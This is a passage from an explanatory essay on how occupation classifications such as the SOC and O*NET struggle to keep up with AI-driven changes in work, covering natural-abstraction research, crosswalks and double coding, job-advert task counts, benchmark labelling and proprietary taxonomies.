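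They were very unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved. Researchers have since become better at reading models' internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for turning those states into ordinary language without labelled examples. This should help when people already have a word for the concept, but probably less when they don't.

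### Whether good categories are natural

All these problems would be easier if capable systems ended up with the same categories as people. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn roughly the same high-level concepts, in Wentworth's wording as quoted on LessWrong's *natural abstraction* page. *Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique from 2023, separates this prediction about what systems learn from the mathematical account of which concepts are natural. Evidence for the prediction is not automatically evidence for the mathematical account, or the reverse.

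Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one reasoner's concept is certain to translate into another's. Two reasoners make the same predictions about two parts of the world, but may explain them with different hidden variables. The first reasoner's variable is guaranteed to be computable from the second's if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation:** once you know the variable, one part of the world tells you nothing more about the other.
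2. **Redundancy:** you can work out the variable from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. You can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed state of one portion gives you almost no information about a distant one.

If both reasoners' variables satisfy mediation, redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. The second reasoner could use either part of the world itself as the hidden variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. The first reasoner's variable must therefore be computable from each part alone. The results still hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately, but many situations contain no variable that satisfies them.

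The same test can be applied to occupations, with records of a nurse's Monday and Thursday as the two parts of the world. Redundancy plausibly holds, because either record would probably show that the person is a nurse. But mediation fails. If a hospital's nurses are divided equally among four wards and never change ward, Monday's record shows which ward a nurse works in on Thursday, while knowing only that the person is a nurse does not. The two records therefore share two bits of information that the occupation doesn't explain.

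Adding the ward to the category would remove those two bits, but nurses on one ward also have different duties, so the test favours ever finer categories, down to individual jobs. The SOC stops at Registered Nurses for practical reasons, such as what surveys can measure. A capable learner might rediscover nursing and still have no reason to stop at that level of detail.

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, notes that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, dogs and trees as examples and rarely deals with ideas such as friendship or loyalty. A commenter on the essay doubts that even "chair" is natural, because stools and airline seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. An occupation defined by its purpose is similar, since people who correct AI drafts and people who audit the software belong in one group only for someone who cares about reliable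 texts.

What a system can observe also matters. *Abstractions are not Natural* compares two systems that differ only in that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. The second would probably not develop a concept of blue. A supporter of the hypothesis can attribute this to the camera, but the hypothesis then covers only systems that receive similar information. A system trained on payroll records and one trained on work diaries would have the same trouble agreeing about translators. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, defends the weaker claim that systems often converge but may stop doing so if their design or training changes. It compares them to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes under similar pressures.

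Measurements of neural networks support a limited kind of convergence. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual measures exaggerate this trend. Larger networks score as more alike even when they have nothing in common, partly because researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match.

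To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that, for example, pictures no longer matched their captions, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart those items are. Chance explains little of that agreement, because in a set of 1,001 items, two unrelated networks' ten nearest neighbours for each item would overlap by only about 1% on average.

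*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also finds that agreement about neighbours is robust. It objects that earlier comparisons of local and global similarity changed the scale and the kind of property measured at the same time. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure does not show that two networks represent the same thing.

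For occupations, agreement about neighbours is useful but doesn't settle the hardest cases. Two networks might both place emergency call-takers near police officers and near receptionists, but this doesn't show where the boundary between those groups lies or which side call-takers belong on.

### Where the comparison with occupation codes fails

The Office of Management and Budget has the authority to revise occupation codes, so when it merged two kinds of software developer, the merged code became the correct one for both. Emergency call-takers think their code is in the wrong group, but they don't dispute what the code currently is. An AI system with an outdated code can look up the new one.

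No such office exists for human values. Legislators can define "person" for the purposes of a law, but many people would still think a bad definition was wrong, even though it was official. Armstrong notes that philosophers who believe in objective moral truths and those who don't can agree that nobody has yet written down a moral system precise enough to build into a machine. He thinks people are better at judging whether a particular extension of a value is an improvement, and he would rather work on those steps than on an ideal endpoint.

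Asking people is therefore the obvious substitute for an authority, but unlike looking up a code, it depends on the system's changing model. According to Arbital, an instruction to consult the programmers relies on the category "programmer", which the system has to find in that model like any other category. People may also disagree, or have preferences about how their values should be extended, so there may be no neutral method of translation.

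Even for occupations, the classification authority can settle only part of the question. If the SOC committee decided that translating includes correcting AI drafts but not auditing software, statisticians would know where to count the auditors. The ministry would still have to say whether it had promised to protect a job title, a kind of work or a service to readers.

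## Ways to keep categories current, and what they cost

Whichever promise the ministry made, its officials need categories that fit what translators do now and figures they can compare with those from the year of the promise. Having both is hard because every change to the categories makes the old figures harder to use. Statistical offices usually respond by converting old codes into new ones. Researchers have tried other remedies, such as counting the tasks employers mention in job adverts or writing a separate list for one fast-moving field.

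### Coding the same records twice

An ordinary crosswalk doesn't show how many people moved to each new code, so statisticians take records already coded under the old list and code them again under the new one. They call this double coding.

Laughlin's *From a 6 Digit to a 4 Digit Code* describes how the US Census Bureau did this for the 2018 edition of the SOC. A program and clerical coders recoded survey answers from 2014 to 2017. For example, a person who answered "Project manager" in 2015 would have been under Managers, All Other in the old list and would probably be under project management specialists in the new one. The Bureau compared the two sets of codes to calculate conversion rates, the shares of people under an old code who belong under each new one. Beckhusen (2020) gives the rates for converting 2010 codes to 2018 codes.

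Laughlin illustrates the method with an earlier revision, which took three specialist occupations out of Registered Nurses. The 2009 survey counted 1,933,000 people under the old code, and about 96% of them belonged in the new, narrower one.

| New occupation | 2009 count after conversion | 2010 count under the new codes | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 1,855,680 | 1,900,000 | +2% |
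| Nurse practitioners | 52,191 | 66,259 | +27% |
| Nurse anesthetists | 15,464 | 20,060 | +30% |
| Nurse midwives | 3,866 | 2,413 | −38% |

The result for the large group looks sensible, but the country is very unlikely to have lost 38% of its midwives in a year. The conversion rate for midwives was 0.2%. If that figure is rounded, the true rate could be from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would give between about 2,900 and 4,800 midwives. Small samples probably account for much of the remaining gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in *Occupational and industry classification systems used in the Current Population Survey* that converted figures show a general trend but are "not likely to be useful for precise point-to-point comparisons".

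Having old and new codes for the same people also helps expose mistakes. The UK's Labour Force Survey switched to a new list at the start of 2021, and a fault in the handling of extra information put some people under the wrong codes. To find out which occupations the fault had affected, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2022) compared the old and new codes of people it had interviewed both just before and just after the switch. A government notice, *The revision of miscoded occupational data*, then announced a correction to the survey's data.

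### What conversion loses

Suppose an old code covers 1,000 people, and double coding shows that 600 of them belong under new code B and 400 under new code C. A researcher who wants new codes for the old records has three choices:

| Method | Count for B | Count for C | People with the right new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put everyone under the larger category | 1,000 | 0 | 600 |
| Assign people at random, 60% to B and 40% to C | 600 | 400 | 520 |
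| Read and recode every answer | 600 | 400 | 1,000, apart from coders' mistakes |

Random assignment gets the totals right but gives the right code to only 60% of the 600 and 40% of the 400, an average of 520 people in total. It also erases differences between the groups. If people in B earn $80,000 and people in C earn $50,000, each converted group will average about $68,000. When the survey starts using the new codes, pay in B will appear to rise by $12,000 and pay in C to fall by $18,000, although nobody's pay has changed.

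The 60/40 split is also accurate only for the years the office double-coded. If C made up 20% of the old group five years earlier, the converted series will show 400 people in C that year when there were 200. If C has 500 people now, its growth will look like 25% when it was 150%. Conversion therefore understates growth in rising occupations, which are often the ones a revision adds.

Researchers use the crude first method because it gives the right code to the most people. Williams and Flood (2020), in *Harmonizing the 2010 and 2002 Census Occupation Coding Schemes*, quote an example from IPUMS, a project that prepares census and survey data for researchers. Of the people coded as gaming managers in 2000, 65% would have been coded as managers of restaurants and lodgings under the 1990 codes, and 35% as managers of service organisations. IPUMS coded all of them as managers of restaurants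 and lodgings.

Mergers are easier to handle than splits, because adding the old counts of the merged codes gives the exact count for the combined code. IPUMS's *2010 Census Occupation Coding Scheme* sorts the changes between two lists by type, including codes that were only relabelled, merged or split. A researcher moving old records to a new list can therefore concentrate on the splits.

According to ONS, the UK tables comparing the 2010 and 2020 lists leave out answers too vague to code under either list, so their published shares describe only the clearer answers. *Presentation of estimates*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports converting ten years of figures using an "assumed relationship" between the two lists, with no significant effect on the trend. Crosswalks are also revised over time. In IPUMS's *OCC2010 Revision History (crosswalk request)*, staff had to supply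 older conversion tables to a user who wanted to reproduce a previous version of an IPUMS occupation variable.

### Counting tasks in adverts

Conversion needs a new list, and the next edition of the SOC is not due until 2028. In the meantime, adverts can show changes from month to month. Meisenbacher and colleagues processed their 155 million adverts with the Job Ad Analysis Toolkit (JAAT), a set of open-source programs they wrote. One program matches adverts to O\*NET's tasks, and others pick out the job title, skills, employer and wage. The researchers added ESCO's skills because O\*NET describes skills in too little detail for this purpose. The results are monthly figures by occupation, industry and state from 2015 to 2025.

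Meisenbacher and colleagues build their counts from the bottom up but use the existing categories in O\*NET and ESCO. Their reason is that when a clustering program forms the categories, someone has to choose the number of clusters, and two teams that choose differently end up with incompatible lists.

Using the same programs and the same O\*NET release for every year's adverts prevents a new release from breaking the series. Anyone who has kept the text of the adverts can also process it again with a later release. The series can still mislead, because employers change how they write adverts, large firms and highly educated workers are over-represented, and one advert may represent several vacancies or none.

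Meisenbacher and colleagues tested the programs on text not used for training, and also had a language model judge the results. A later use of the toolkit shows why a second check is worthwhile. In JAAT's *Extensions of occupational relatedness*, the task-matching program found 6,187 different O\*NET tasks in 111,109 workplace accident reports. The researchers removed 127 emergency-response tasks, which probably appeared because rescuers had come to the scene. GPT-6 Astra then looked for evidence that each of the remaining 6,060 tasks had played a part in an accident, and kept 610.

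Some of the other 90% were correct matches, since a report can mention a task that had nothing to do with the injury. But a list of dangerous tasks made from the raw matches would have been ten times too long. The researchers also warn that they have not reviewed every match between a sentence and a task.

### Splitting tasks into smaller activities

Many O\*NET statements combine several activities, so it is hard to tell which part of a task an AI system can do. For example, "Clean and manipulate raw data using statistical software" contains at least two. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) split O\*NET's tasks into 15,989 "atomic activities", each with a verb and an object, and arranged them in a tree they call a deep ontology.

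The tree starts with "Act", which divides into acting on information, acting on physical objects, and interacting. Its branches are typically nine levels deep. O\*NET's task "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs" contains the atomic activity "Select method", which belongs under "Select", "Decide" and, higher up, "Create information". Activities do not belong to particular occupations, so a laboratory technician and a caterer could share "Select method", although O\*NET gives them no task in common.

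The tree also allows inheritance, meaning that if AI can do an activity, the researchers assume it can do the more specific activities below it unless someone overrides the assumption. For example, AI can write, so it can probably write reports and emails, but the researchers would make an exception for deeply personal love letters.

Cai and colleagues used the tree to sort 13,275 AI applications from an online directory and found that 92% of them fell under 6.8% of the activities. Some activities, such as "Collaborate" and "Authorize", had no applications, but this is weak evidence that AI can't do them. The researchers sorted each application by its primary activity, so a general chatbot that people use for hundreds of purposes counts once, and a directory of products omits software that companies build for themselves.

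Automated classification did much of the sorting, and people edited the results. New activities could go into existing branches without changing the upper levels, which should help with comparisons over time. But Cai and colleagues started from O\*NET's tasks, so they inherited its omissions. Nordqvist reports 79 such omissions, tasks that came up in the TaskNet interviews but had no O\*NET counterpart.

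### A separate list for AI research

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wants more detail about AI research work, because forecasters would like to know how close AI is to doing it by itself. O\*NET is little help. Its nearest occupation is Computer and Information Research Scientists, whose first task, to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

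Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, including monitoring training runs and keeping large computer clusters working. Its researchers rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. They admit the ratings are subjective and have asked AI researchers to send corrections.

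They divided tasks by an unusual rule, trying to split any task if AI would plausibly automate two parts of it at very different times. This suits a list for tracking automation, but people who disagree about the future of AI may then also disagree about what the tasks are.

As with exposure scores, adding tasks to the list would change any average calculated from it, even if AI's abilities stayed the same. To keep the figures comparable, the researchers would have to report results for both the old and new lists for a while, as statistical offices do with double coding.

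AI systems might also do research in ways that no list of human tasks describes. For example, Epoch AI suggests that they may not need to write each other memos about their findings. The researchers accept that they would then have to change the list.

### Stating what a benchmark tests

Some of the confusion about AI and work comes from how people describe test results. A benchmark labelled "legal" or "software engineering" may test only a few of the things lawyers or programmers do. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, recommend that designers state which work activity a benchmark represents, what setting the system worked in, and which product they scored.

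SWE-bench, for example, gives a system a real issue from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with the code as it stood at the time. The system's patch counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. A high score is good evidence that a system can write patches that pass under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that it can clarify what a client wants, review a colleague's code or plan a release.

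Hua and colleagues developed a set of activity names for designers to use. They took task statements from O\*NET 30.2, rewrote them without references to particular professions and grouped similar ones. A panel of experts then reduced the groups to 18 activities. When the researchers applied these labels to 12,464 statements, 1,732 fell under "analysis" and only 30 under "rule-enforcement". These counts don't measure how many workers do each activity or how many hours they spend on it. The corpus excludes manual and routine clerical tasks, so a benchmark for data entry would probably need a label from elsewhere.

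Even these labels depend on which O\*NET release is used. The researchers selected occupations partly by Job Zone, O\*NET's rating of how much preparation an occupation needs. Release 30.2 reduced the number of Job Zones from five to four and updated the assignments of 325 occupations, so the same filter would probably select different occupations if applied to an earlier release.

### The 2026 consultation on O\*NET

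The Department of Labor could improve O\*NET, the source that most of these projects start from. On 9 June 2026 it asked the public for ideas on modernising O\*NET and CareerOneStop, its website for people looking for work or training. It wants O\*NET to be more timely and detailed and easier to combine with other data (Federal Register, 2026). Anyone from jobseekers to software developers could reply by 10 August, and the department promised to post all the replies. It will not award contracts or grants on the basis of the replies.

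Two of the replies come from groups that use the data quite differently. The National Career Development Association (NCDA, 2026), whose members advise people on careers, wants O\*NET to remain free, public and comparable across the country. It supports using job adverts and AI as extra evidence, provided O\*NET labels each item with its source, date, method and limits. 1EdTech (2026), an education technology group replying with a coalition, wants the government to maintain authoritative data and adopt existing open standards instead of building another website for end users.

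O\*NET plans to expand its description of working conditions from 57 elements to 81, adding elements such as remote work and electronic monitoring. In May 2026 it reorganised its whole structure and published a crosswalk for people who had built software on the old one. Its file of new and revised tasks, described in O\*NET's *Emerging Tasks*, gives the date and source of each entry and links each revised task to the original.

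The number of occupations updated each year is a poor measure of this progress. O\*NET (2026) counts all 923 occupations as updated in each year from 2022 to 2025. But a change to any kind of data counts as an update, and the sources include web research and machine learning. Far fewer occupations get new task ratings in a year.

Updates can also have legal effects. O\*NET (2023) lists federal regulations that mention its data. One of them, on colleges' eligibility for federal programmes, defines a "recognized occupation" partly by its SOC or O\*NET code. Immigration rules also use O\*NET. According to JD Supra's *Recent O\*NET Updates May Impact PERM and H-1B Filings*, when O\*NET lowers an occupation's Job Zone, an employer who still asks for the same degree may have to offer a foreign worker higher pay, because the requirement no longer counts as normal for the occupation. Officials use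 the release in force when they set the wage, so the required wage can change even if the job hasn't.

| Remedy | Who decides on the categories | How errors come to light | Comparison over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalks and double coding | Statistical offices | Staff compare codes for the same people | Good for large groups, poor for small or fast-growing ones |
| Counts from adverts | O\*NET and ESCO | Tests on new text; outsiders can rerun the programs | Good if one version processes every year's text |
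| Deep ontology | The research team | Human editing | Better for broad branches than for detailed activities |
| AI-research list | Epoch AI's researchers | Comments from AI researchers | Needs results for old and new lists together |
| Benchmark labels | Each benchmark's designers | Readers compare the claim with the test | Possible only if the activity, setting and scoring stay the same |
| Reform of O\*NET | Department of Labor | Worker surveys and public comments | Breaks unless O\*NET publishes a crosswalk |

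### Keeping a slow list beside the faster ones

The best argument for a slow public list is that mistakes in faster lists then do little harm. An SOC code for prompt engineers would have had to stay until the next revision. A faster list could have included them for a year and then removed them without disrupting the official series, and researchers would still have had a count for that year.

This works as long as each record has a code from both lists. Suppose 1,000 people supervise AI agents, with 500 coded in the SOC as Software Developers and the rest under two other occupations. All 1,000 can be counted together under the faster list, while the SOC totals stay comparable with earlier years. Adverts that a program leaves uncoded or sets aside as noise could be used to find candidates for new categories.

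NCDA similarly recommends using the national O\*NET profiles as a stable baseline and adding regional information. The Bureau of Labor Statistics likewise attaches its AI exposure categories to occupation codes and can revise the categories without changing the codes. A list that changes slowly also suits much of the work it describes. *O\*NET today and beyond* (2015), by the federal technology team 18F, described O\*NET as a source on lasting occupations such as firefighter, teacher and lawyer.

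The arrangement costs more because somebody has to pay for both sets of codes. It also doesn't help people whose cases depend on the slow list alone, such as the disability claimants whom the Social Security Administration still assesses with the DOT. A faster list would help them only if the rules required officials to use it, or set a date after which they could no longer rely on the old one.

### Lists that companies own

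Companies can revise their lists whenever they like, and some have far more data than any statistical office. The main objection to these lists is that outsiders can't check them. Meisenbacher and colleagues report that firms selling data from job adverts typically don't disclose how they turn the text into categories or how accurate the results are. Their lists of skills are also hard to match to O\*NET or ESCO.

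One independent comparison, by a University of Virginia team in 2019, covered job adverts in a single region. Lightcast, then called Burning Glass, had 24% more adverts than the non-profit source that Meisenbacher and colleagues use, but 29% of Lightcast's adverts were duplicates, compared with 6% of the other source's. Without duplicates, Lightcast had slightly fewer adverts, about 88 for every 94 in the non-profit source.

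The comparison also favours Lightcast in some ways. Lightcast gave an occupation group for 96.6% of its adverts, against 82.7% for the non-profit source, and the two sources' counts by region had a correlation of 0.996. Meisenbacher and colleagues offer a free alternative, so they have some stake in the criticism, and the data may have improved since 2019. But a buyer who can't inspect the method can't know which uses of the data are safe.

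The objection is stronger when the company also sells AI. Suppose a company divides office work into 100 activities and reports that its system can do 40 of them. If it then splits ten of those 40 in two, the system can do 50 of 110, and the share rises from 40% to about 45% with no change in the system. Anyone could repeat the calculation with the original 100 activities if the list were public, but if it is private, readers might not even know that the company had split any. This could happen without dishonesty, because staff are likely to make the finest distinctions in the work their product does best.

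This is more an argument against private categories than against private data. Anthropic and Microsoft, for example, sort their own records of AI use by O\*NET's categories, which anyone can read. TechWolf, a company that works with job data, has published training data and tools that use ESCO's skills.

The UK government's *Taxonomy Evaluation Document* requires a list to have a clear owner and rules for maintaining and updating it. A private list could easily meet these requirements, since a company is a clear owner. To let outsiders check its trends, the company would also have to publish every past edition and a table matching its categories to official codes, which it could do without releasing any customer's data.
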